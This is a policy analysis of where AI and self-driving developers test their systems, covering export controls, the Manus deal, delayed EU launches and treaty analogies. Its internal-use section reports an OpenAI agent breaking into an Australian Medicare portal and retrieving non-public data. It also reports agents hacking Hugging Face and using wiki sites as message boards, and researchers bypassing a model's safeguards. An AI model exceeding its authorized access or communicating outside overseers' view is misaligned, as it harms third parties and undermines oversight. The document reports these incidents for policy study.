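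Annual reports might have arrived too late to save Herzberg, and they help only if officials act on them. In Waymo's case, officials had a record to act on. A fault in construction zones led the company to pause freeway rides in May, and in June it described more than a dozen such incidents in a federal recall report, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. When the fault recurred in November, the DMV could treat it as one that earlier corrections had not fixed. The order came six days after the Burlingame incident.

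Companies can also mislead the regulator. The DMV said Cruise had not initially shown it the footage of its car dragging the pedestrian, and Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. The crash happened on a city street, so other evidence of it existed. A regulator that depends entirely on the developer's account would find such an omission much harder to catch.

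Since 2021 the US federal regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars anywhere in the country, so a developer can no longer avoid all reporting by moving its tests to another state, as Uber could in 2016. The new UN texts add monitoring and reporting after a car goes on sale, but they do not require a company to tell one country about a prototype that crashed in another.

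## Where AI developers train, test and release their systems

No public evidence shows that a frontier AI developer has moved a risky test to another country to escape a safety rule. Developers have threatened to leave jurisdictions with strict rules, rented computers abroad to use chips they could not buy at home, and held products back from Europe. Some of this is regulatory arbitrage, but the rules involved mostly concerned chips, privacy and competition. Developers can also avoid oversight without relocating, and in 2026 this did more visible harm than relocation did.

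### Threats to leave

In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave. In June, more than 150 executives of European companies, including Airbus and Siemens, warned in an open letter that the Act could push innovative companies abroad. OpenAI announced an office in Dublin that September. The Act became law in 2024, and Mistral, the leading European developer of large models, kept its headquarters in Paris.

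In August 2024, OpenAI made a similar prediction about California, writing that a state bill on frontier AI could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody could test the prediction. The bill would have covered companies doing business in California wherever they were based, so a developer would have gained little by moving its headquarters to Texas. After California enacted a weaker law in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all stayed.

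In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) mainly criticizes the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief survives because it suits companies that prefer freedom to accountability and politicians who prefer simple stories, and he cites OpenAI's 2023 threat in support.

The charge fits OpenAI's threat well, since OpenAI gave up nothing by making it and dropped it after two days. But a company with a lobbying motive can still be telling the truth. Amazon wanted looser drone rules when it told the US Senate that it was testing abroad, and it was in fact doing so. Self-driving truck companies did go to Texas while California kept them off its roads. Unlike OpenAI, Amazon and the truck companies could point to a test that the rules at home had blocked or delayed.

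Abiri also claims that investment flows towards regulated markets, which would make relocation unlikely. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. The effects of those rules on relocation vary widely by industry, so they are a poor guide to what a handful of AI companies would do.

### Where the computers are

A developer that wants to test a frontier system abroad needs somewhere to run it. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that University of Oxford researchers had counted 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of the data centres that other firms use for AI work. The research group Epoch AI estimated the same year that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch could identify, and China about 15%.

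Few of the 32 countries could therefore host the training of a frontier model, but many more could host tests of a finished one, because testing may need far fewer chips. These counts are more than a year old, and several governments have been trying to join the list.

The Gulf states have made some of the largest offers. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. That November, Elon Musk's xAI announced a 500-megawatt centre in Saudi Arabia with the state-backed firm Humain. The US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to each of G42 and Humain, with security conditions.

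Electricity, money and fast construction attracted these companies abroad. Safety rules are unlikely to have driven them there, because no US federal law required them to test their models. Local opposition at home may have added to the appeal, though it does not always make a developer relocate. When the city council of Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large data centre in August 2025, the developer continued the project at the same site, outside the city limits, with a different cooling system.

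The Gulf offers still make a future haven more plausible. If the United States banned a type of test, a company that already had computers in Abu Dhabi could run it there without shipping any chips. The host government would have a large investment to protect, and residents would have little power to object.

Chinese companies are the clearest case of developers moving AI work abroad because of a rule. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported that in early 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each, carrying 80 terabytes of data to train a model on rented Nvidia machines. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres.

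Renting the chips can be legal even when buying them is not. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that American export controls have not traditionally covered the use of American software from abroad over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access.

These companies went abroad for chips, and there is no sign that they wanted to escape a safety rule. But their experience shows how easy moving abroad can be. The engineers needed some plane tickets and a few suitcases. A developer facing a ban on a particular kind of training could do the same if a data centre abroad had enough chips to rent.

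### Whether a frontier company could leave the United States

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* makes the most detailed case against relocation. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, considers a company that wants to free itself from the American government altogether. Its argument runs as follows:

1. A company that kept using American cloud services would still be under American control. To become independent, it would have to move its chips, staff, money and models.
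2. AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations. Taking them out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them, and the president can tighten the controls without Congress.
3. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets or block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Almost any move would involve such a transaction.
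4. The company could not leave secretly. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier company would need to move millions.
5. It could not abandon its American assets and start again. It would lose most of its computers, its investors, its banks and its models, and the government could press chipmakers not to supply it.
6. The government would want to stop it, because both parties treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security.

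The steps about hardware are the strongest. Moving a million chips in batches of 3,000 would take more than 300 shipments, and the government already knows where the large data centres are. In the relocation condition, the chance of a penalty would be close to 100% and the loss could be most of the company.

The emergency-powers step has a legal weakness. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Act does not allow controls on "informational materials", and that an AI model and its outputs arguably qualify. A company might therefore win the right to send its model abroad, but it would still struggle to pay its staff if the president froze its bank accounts. President Trump recently lost in court over his tariffs, but Redwood considers that ruling very different because tariffs are taxes, not outright restrictions.

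The rules on the models themselves are also incomplete. The Biden administration planned to put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the export-control list. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. The Commerce Department can still send a single company a letter requiring it to get a licence, as it did in June 2026.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US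 government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned the next day.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an interest in showing that the order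 was unnecessary, but government evaluators agreed that Fable's safeguards were very strong.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect at once. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence uses by Russia, China and some other countries, although the order applied to every foreign national. It also cited a law allowing interim controls on emerging technologies. The *Harvard Law Review* essay casts doubt on whether these provisions were enough to support the order. Fable's users send questions and receive answers without seeing the weights or source code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. A lawsuit over the order began on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later.

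The head of the export-control bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). To end the controls, Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively, DW reported, citing the Commerce Secretary's letter. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models for testing before release.

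This supports Redwood's claims about power and political will. The government stopped a leading company's best models within hours, without Congress, on a contested legal theory. It would be much easier to target weights sent to a foreign data centre than answers sent to a foreign user, because weights are, in Rozenshtein's view, the clearest fit for export control.

The episode is less reassuring about single tests. The government acted because Amazon had examined a model that was already on sale and someone passed on the results. If a company quietly ran an unreleased model in a data centre abroad, outsiders probably would not know. Redwood's argument hardly applies to such a test, because the company would stay where it is, with no shipment of chips, no mass departure of staff and no visible loss of American leadership.

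The government's willingness to intervene would also depend on which rule the company was avoiding. An administration would presumably try to stop the company from running a test abroad if it had banned that test itself, but it might not mind if the company was avoiding a state safety law that the administration disliked.

### Manus and the reach of a home government

A government can still pursue a company that has moved abroad, as China did when it ordered the reversal of Meta's deal to buy Manus. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. Its founders started the business in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it was buying the company, for about $2 billion according to Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and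 that Manus would close its operations in China.

On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the sale complied with laws on export controls, technology transfer and investment abroad. In March the authorities called the two founders to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). On 27 April the state planning agency prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement that gave no reasons, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

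Meta said the deal had been legal, but the parties unwound it. Some of the former investors bought Manus back for $2 billion, and Tencent, a Chinese technology company, became the largest shareholder, according to Caixin Global's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). TechNode reports that the original founders run Manus again.

Safety rules do not appear to have caused the move to Singapore. American law limits investment in Chinese AI companies, and China tries to stop AI founders from taking their businesses abroad. Entrepreneur's *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* describes "Singapore-washing" as a way to avoid interference by both governments, though it worked only until Beijing objected.

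China could not enforce its laws in Singapore, where work continued at Manus's offices, but it had power over the founders once they returned to Beijing. A home-state rule can work in the same way if a developer's key people have family, property or citizenship at home. But Meta had publicly announced the $2 billion sale that China stopped, which made it much easier to notice than a test would be. Manus was also a small company, and it is unclear how the same methods would work on a developer with thousands of staff in several countries.

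### Products that reach Europe late

A developer can also stay where it is and keep its product out of a market with strict rules. Several AI products launched in the EU months after they launched elsewhere.

| Product | First public release | Release in the EU | Law that caused difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Data protection |
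| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | OpenAI named none |

Apple's delay in bringing Apple Intelligence to iPhones in the EU is the best evidence that a rule caused a late release. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, applied to the iPhone's operating system but not to the Mac's. Europeans who set their Macs to American English could use Apple Intelligence from October 2024, while iPhone owners had to wait five more months. A general reluctance to launch in Europe would have delayed both.

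None of these delays is clearly due to the AI Act's safety duties, which did not yet apply to general-purpose models when the four products came out. The list consists of well-known cases, so it cannot show how often companies delay. It is still some evidence against a Brussels effect for AI.

Delaying a system's release in Europe can have a similar result to moving its tests elsewhere. The first months of public use are a large field trial, and people outside Europe go through it first. By the time Europeans get the product, the company may already have fixed its worst faults. Delaying a release is often easier than moving a test, since the developer only has to wait before selling in one market.

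### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough computers can then run the model, change it or remove its safeguards. Neither the developer nor the person testing it needs to relocate. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026.

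Open models limit how long a rule on closed models can keep a dangerous ability out of reach. If a country imposed a six-month safety review on its developers, an open model about as capable as the one under review might appear elsewhere before the review ended. Someone in a country with no rules could then run the tests that the review was meant to prevent.

The three-month lag probably underestimates the gap in dangerous abilities. Benchmarks measure only some skills, and the leading laboratories have stronger, unreleased models. The lag might also grow if closed models advanced more slowly. Foreign developers can train their models on the answers of American models, a method called distillation, and Anthropic has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing so. A strict rule that slowed the leaders could therefore slow some of their followers too.

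Nobody can reliably recall a model once people have copied it. Anthropic could switch off Fable worldwide because it ran the model on servers it controlled. American export rules also exempt widely published software, so the Commerce Department would find it much harder to use the same kind of order against an open model. In 2024, Meta's licence for some open models gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU. Such a licence can deter a large European company, but it does not stop anyone from downloading a copy.

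### Internal use and the Medicare breach

Most current duties begin when a model is released, so a company can use a powerful model internally for months with little outside supervision. Models used this way may also have fewer safeguards than the versions customers receive. Large developers must send California's government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they make those assessments themselves.

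In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then found a way into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system.

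The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or passwords, deleted anything, or kept access.

The breach happened while OpenAI was trying out a system, and no customer was involved. OpenAI found it in a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". AFP's *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reports that the company was running training exercises to rate its models' performance. It is less certain whether this particular run was meant to train the model or to evaluate it.

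OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox where the public can report security problems. Officials first saw the message the next day, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent. On 24 September, the government publicly revealed the breach and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response (Coker 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

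This case did not involve a testing haven, since OpenAI had not moved its testing to avoid a rule. The location of its computers hardly mattered, because the agent reached the portal over the internet. Australia could not have inspected the run beforehand and learned of it only when the company wrote to it. A treaty governing where companies test would have done little for Australia unless it also required them to keep their agents from reaching other people's computers.

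A duty to evaluate models before release would not by itself have prevented the breach, since the harm came before any release. It could make such incidents more common, because developers would run more evaluations. A useful rule would have to set standards for how developers contain a system while they test it.

Besides the Medicare breach, OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its systems broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which Altman called a "significant security incident during evaluation of our models", Newsday reports. In September, after a report that its agents had taken over a German wiki, the company admitted that they had used wiki sites as message boards and said more transparency was needed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It is unclear whether the wiki incident also arose in testing.

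In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that OpenAI mentioned earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026 but would not describe or count them. Nobody outside the company knows how many there were. The office also asks how often in the past year a model used internally exceeded its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI disclosed to anyone.

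### What nobody can observe yet

Developers have mostly stayed where they were, but this is weak evidence that strict rules would not move them. Under today's rules, a developer has almost nothing to gain by moving, so tests should stay at home whether or not a ban would push them abroad. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a ban on a valuable AI test would push it abroad should therefore still think the chance is about 50% after seeing no moves.

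If companies began moving their tests, outsiders could not count the moves, because no public record shows where the tests take place. The cases that became public involved a $2 billion sale, a product with millions of users and a hacked government website, whereas a well-contained test in Abu Dhabi would look like any other use of a data centre.

A rule that delayed or forbade something developers badly wanted to do would provide much better evidence. One possible example is the limits on automated AI research that a draft bill in Congress might allow. Regulators would need to start recording where this research takes place before the limits applied, so that they could compare its location before and after.

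## How other treaties have dealt with states outside them

Any agreement on AI tests would have to deal with countries that stay outside it. Governments have faced the same problem with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, unsafe ships, corporate taxes and nuclear explosions, and took a different approach each time. These four selected cases suggest how each approach works and what it depends on, but they cannot show how often it succeeds.

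### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its Article 4 penalizes states that stay outside the treaty by restricting trade with them. Parties had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. The current text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, also provides for bans on importing products that contain the chemicals and forbids new subsidies for exporting equipment that would help a non-party make them.

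Under the article, a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, so it cannot keep trading freely by joining the original treaty and ignoring the later amendments. A non-party can keep trading if the parties find that it complies fully with the controls. The trade limits therefore penalise a country more for using the chemicals than for refusing to join.

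Developing countries that used little of the chemicals also got ten extra years to phase them out, and from 1991 a fund financed by richer parties paid the extra cost of switching. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to create the fund. The protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations, and they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls.

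It is hard to say how much of this the trade limits achieved, because substitutes for CFCs were becoming available at the same time. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, before any trade limit applied. A country might also join only because of both effects together. Suppose that giving up CFCs would cost a country $10 million and bring it $2 million in benefits, and that staying outside the treaty would cost it $5 million in lost trade. The country stays out, because joining would cost $10 million and gain it only $7 million in benefits and preserved trade. If better substitutes cut the cost of switching to $6 million, it joins. Without the trade limits, it would stay out even at $6 million, because it would gain only $2 million.

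In this example the country joins only because of both measures, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the result. A $4 million payment from the fund would have the same effect as the cheaper substitutes. If the cost of switching fell below $2 million, the country would give up CFCs without any treaty. Barrett's theory of treaty participation fits either explanation, since the protocol made it costly to stay outside and substitutes reduced the cost of complying.

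Conditions also favoured the trade limits. Most producers were inside the treaty when the limits began, so members could do without the outsiders' goods. Customs officers could check a shipment of CFCs or a refrigerator that contained them.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required the parties to consider restricting goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 the parties decided that this was not feasible. They could not check how a product was made. A country that wanted to refuse AI models because of how their developers had tested them would face the same difficulty, unless it could demand records of the tests, as EU officials do with the safety files for cosmetics.

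Joining the protocol did not guarantee compliance either. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They relied on air measurements rather than government reports.

### Port inspections and flags of convenience

A ship at sea is mainly subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies. Many owners register their ships in countries with which they have little other connection, to get lower taxes, cheaper crews or lighter supervision. Critics call these flags of convenience. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have the largest registries of this kind. Changing a ship's flag takes some paperwork but no change of route, so an owner can move a ship to another country's jurisdiction with little effort.

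Port State control limits what a shipowner gains by registering a ship in a state outside a treaty. When a ship enters a foreign port, officials there can inspect it against international standards and detain it until the owner fixes any serious faults. The main treaties on ship safety, pollution and working conditions at sea also require parties to give ships from non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than their own.

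Suppose country A belongs to the pollution treaty and country B does not. B has no duties under the treaty, but a tanker flying B's flag must meet the treaty's standards when it calls at A's port. A is regulating a ship in its own territory, so this is consistent with the rule that treaties bind only states that consent to them.

Ports coordinate these inspections through regional agreements. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding has 28 members in Europe and Canada, although Russia's membership has been suspended since 2022. According to Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), inspectors made 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found faults in 60% of them. They detained ships 688 times, or in 4.2% of inspections, compared with about 3% in 2019. Members also banned 19 ships from their ports. The detention rate varies greatly by flag:

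| Flag | Inspections, 2023–25 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 29% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 32% | Black |

The white, grey and black lists rank flags by their detentions over three years, with an allowance for chance. Cameroon had 44 detentions, almost three times the 15 that would move a flag with as many inspections from grey to black. Ships from white-list flags can qualify for inspections every two or three years, while high-risk ships face one about every six months. This difference gives a registry a reason to turn away bad ships, in addition to the embarrassment of being publicly listed. The Financial Action Task Force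 also relies on that embarrassment.

The three largest open registries are all on the white list, so a flag of convenience does not necessarily mean a ship is unsafe. Their detention rates are still well above Denmark's. These rates do not measure how much port inspections improve safety, partly because inspectors choose ships they expect to be risky. They also do not explain the rise since 2019, and the Paris MoU found no particular type of fault behind it.

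Port inspections cannot reach a ship that never calls at a member's port. The Paris MoU reports that some possibly substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping, and that false flags and forged certificates are a growing problem. Owners might also prefer ports with lenient inspectors, though there are now nine regional agreements, which share information. Members of the Asia-Pacific agreement carried out a record 35,546 inspections in 2025, and their detention rate fell, according to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

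Port inspections work because a cargo ship earns money by visiting ports, and most of its dangerous faults are still present when it arrives. An AI developer, however, can sell its product without bringing anything in for inspection, and the finished product may show no sign that a dangerous test took place.

### The global minimum tax

Large companies have long avoided tax by recording profits in low-tax countries. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15% for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The agreement is not a treaty, and each country writes the rules into its own law. More than 65 had begun to do so by January 2026, according to CommBank's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026).

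Suppose a French group records €100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%. The group pays €5 million there, which is €10 million less than the minimum. Three rules determine who collects the difference:

1. The low-tax country can collect the €10 million itself, through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it does not, France can collect the money from the parent company, under the "income inclusion rule".
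3. If the parent's country has not adopted that rule, other countries where the group operates can collect the money, under the "undertaxed profits rule".

The group pays €15 million in every case. The low-tax country cannot attract the group by staying outside the agreement, and it loses €10 million in revenue if it lets other countries collect the tax. The real calculation first exempts some profit based on the group's payroll and physical assets in the country. If this exempted €20 million, the top-up would be €8 million. A low rate can therefore still attract staff and factories, but it does much less to attract profits that exist mainly on paper.

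Ireland shows how this changes a government's incentives. It built its economy partly on a 12.5% corporate tax rate, but it now charges the largest companies 15%. The government expects the higher rate to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

The United States was a harder case. It had supported the agreement in 2021, but Congress never adopted the rules, and President Trump rejected them in January 2025. Republicans in Congress then proposed a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. They dropped it after the G7 countries agreed that June to exempt corporate groups with American parent companies from the second and third rules, on the grounds that the United States already had its own minimum tax. The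 wider group of countries put the exemption into effect on 5 January 2026, as Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) describes.

Once a country adopts the exemption, it applies there to financial years that begin in 2026 or later. Taxmann's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Global Minimum Tax Package* explains that the United States is the only country that has qualified so far and that domestic top-up taxes still apply in full.

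If the group in the example were American, it would still pay €15 million in a low-tax country with a domestic top-up tax. In a country without one, it would pay €5 million plus whatever it owed under American law. The American minimum tax combines profits from different countries, so high taxes paid in one can reduce what a group owes on lightly taxed profits in another. A low-tax country can therefore attract American profits again, and it has less reason to collect the top-up because no other country can collect it. Ireland, which hosts many large American companies, was still planning to collect its own top-up in December 2026.

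Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, call the 2026 arrangement flawed but better than abandoning the tax. The OECD's business advisory body welcomed it partly because it "averts potential retaliatory tax measures", according to Bloomberg Government's *New Global Tax Deal Delivers Clarity, OECD's Business Group Says* (2026). Both views suggest that participating countries could not easily make the United States accept the original rules. A small tax haven could not have threatened them with retaliation in the same way.

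The tax also depends on information that an AI agreement would lack. Companies already keep audited accounts for each country. If a developer avoided a safety review in one country, another country could in principle do the review instead, but only if it knew about the test.

### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

Unlike these arrangements, the 1996 test ban does not take effect until the most important states have joined. It names 44 states with nuclear reactors or research programmes and enters into force 180 days after all 44 have ratified it. By July 2026, 179 states had ratified it, but nine of the 44 had not.

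Each of the 44 therefore has a veto. Even if each independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be only about 10%. In practice their decisions are linked, because rivals wait for one another. A state can also regain its veto by revoking its ratification. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the United States' failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

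Drafters accepted this risk because some governments wanted every likely tester to be bound at the same time. A nuclear power that stopped testing while a rival continued could fall behind. The veto protected these governments from that, but it also let any one of the 44 states keep the treaty from binding the rest.

Governments have nevertheless almost stopped carrying out nuclear explosions. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), they carried out more than 2,000 between 1945 and the treaty's adoption, about 40 a year, but only ten in the three decades since. The last declared test was North Korea's in September 2017.

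The treaty may be only partly responsible for the decline in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had already stopped testing by the end of 1992. The largest nuclear powers also had data from hundreds of earlier explosions, and they could maintain their weapons with computer simulations and smaller experiments. These alternatives made testing easier to give up, just as substitutes made it easier to give up CFCs.

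The treaty's monitoring network is already operating, although the treaty has not entered into force. CTBTO, the organisation that runs the network, has certified 307 of the planned 337 facilities, which detect vibrations in the ground, sea and air, as well as radioactive particles. The network detected all six tests that North Korea has declared. According to CTBTO (2026), it can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. For smaller explosions, the treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspicious site, but only once it has entered into force.

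This gap has mattered more since 30 October 2025, when President Trump said he had ordered American nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that Trump had given the order to the Department of War, which does not test nuclear weapons, and that some people thought he meant missiles.

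In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied. The CTBTO's monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart on the day of the alleged test. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO said it could not confidently determine their cause from its data alone.

No government is known to have carried out a nuclear explosion since Trump's statement. In a speech, *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the director of the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the treaty, said the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing that year, though he believed it was still exploring its options. On 30 September the United States set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to the agency responsible for its nuclear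 weapons (NNSA, 2026). A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported that the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites.

In 2023 the head of the American nuclear weapons agency suggested that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to experiments designed to stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. Such visits could replace some of the missing inspections even without a treaty in force. But they would depend on each government's continued consent, so a government with something to hide could end them.

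### Starting early or waiting for the states that matter

The rule for entry into force decides how much power a reluctant state has over everyone else. Countries have tried several versions:

| Agreement | What had to happen first | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 ratifications, from states with two thirds of world consumption | In force within 16 months; every UN member later joined |
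| Global minimum tax | Each country adopts its own law | More than 65 countries started; American groups later won an exemption |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Any 50 ratifications | In force after about three years; no nuclear-armed state has joined |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Ratification by 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows the weakness of starting a treaty with only the willing states. It bans nuclear weapons and nuclear tests, and had 75 parties by July 2026, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union. None of those parties has nuclear weapons, so the test ban mainly binds countries that were not going to test. The Council of Europe's convention on AI needs only five ratifications and could enter into force with a similar gap.

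Starting a treaty early is more useful when members control something outsiders want. The Montreal Protocol's first members could cut outsiders off from a large share of the trade in CFCs, and countries can turn a ship away from their ports whatever its flag. Without such leverage, an early treaty may put only its members' own developers at a disadvantage and leave the most dangerous tests to outsiders. Starting early also lets members build inspection systems and correct mistakes while the group is small.

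Waiting makes more sense when one outsider could cause most of the harm, or when members would refuse to restrain themselves while a rival remained free. But requiring every state on a list to join gives each of them a veto, including those that matter least. The Montreal Protocol compromised by requiring states that accounted for two thirds of consumption to join, without naming any of them. This ensured that the treaty covered most of the problem from the start. A similar threshold would be harder to set for AI tests because there is no public count of where they take place.

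## Proposals for coordinated AI testing rules, checked against the evidence

Most proposals for coordinating AI rules are meant to put countries that don't join at a disadvantage. Far fewer cover developers that test a system but never sell it, although those tests would be among the easiest to move abroad.

### Certifying whole countries

In 2023 Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country's laws and regulators met a minimum standard, much as the Financial Action Task Force assesses controls on money laundering. Each country would still supervise its own developers. Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified countries and could stop selling specialised chips to them.

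This avoids a problem that the parties to the Montreal Protocol could not solve, which was determining from a circuit board how a factory had cleaned it. A country that trusts the certificate needs to know only where an AI product comes from. But a model's origin is less clear than a circuit board's. A company could train a model in one country, adapt it in a second and serve customers from a third, so the agreement would have to specify which country counts as the origin.

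Certification mainly addresses states that stay outside the agreement. A developer in a certified country could still run a dangerous test in an uncertified one, unless certification required each country to regulate its companies abroad. Import limits also don't affect a model that is never sold, though a chip shortage might.

Enforcement may be the larger problem. Most jurisdictions that had passed a travel rule for cryptocurrency had not yet enforced it, and a certifier that checked only the statutes could have approved them all.

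### Chips as the reward for joining

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes enforcement through access to chips more than through trade in finished products. Governments would first require companies to report training runs above a threshold, typically 10²⁶ calculations, and might later require approval for them. An International AI Agency, modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would harmonise and monitor these national rules and help spread AI's benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement would restrict imports of the most advanced chips to countries that complied with the agency's safeguards.

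The plan depends on the small number of companies that make those chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under international export control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. A handful of governments could therefore start with their existing export controls, without waiting for dozens of countries to ratify an agreement. A country that wants large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, would have a strong reason to join.

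Belfield's rules would also apply to training that never leads to a product. They would probably not cover tests of a finished model, because those tests may need too few chips to reach any threshold.

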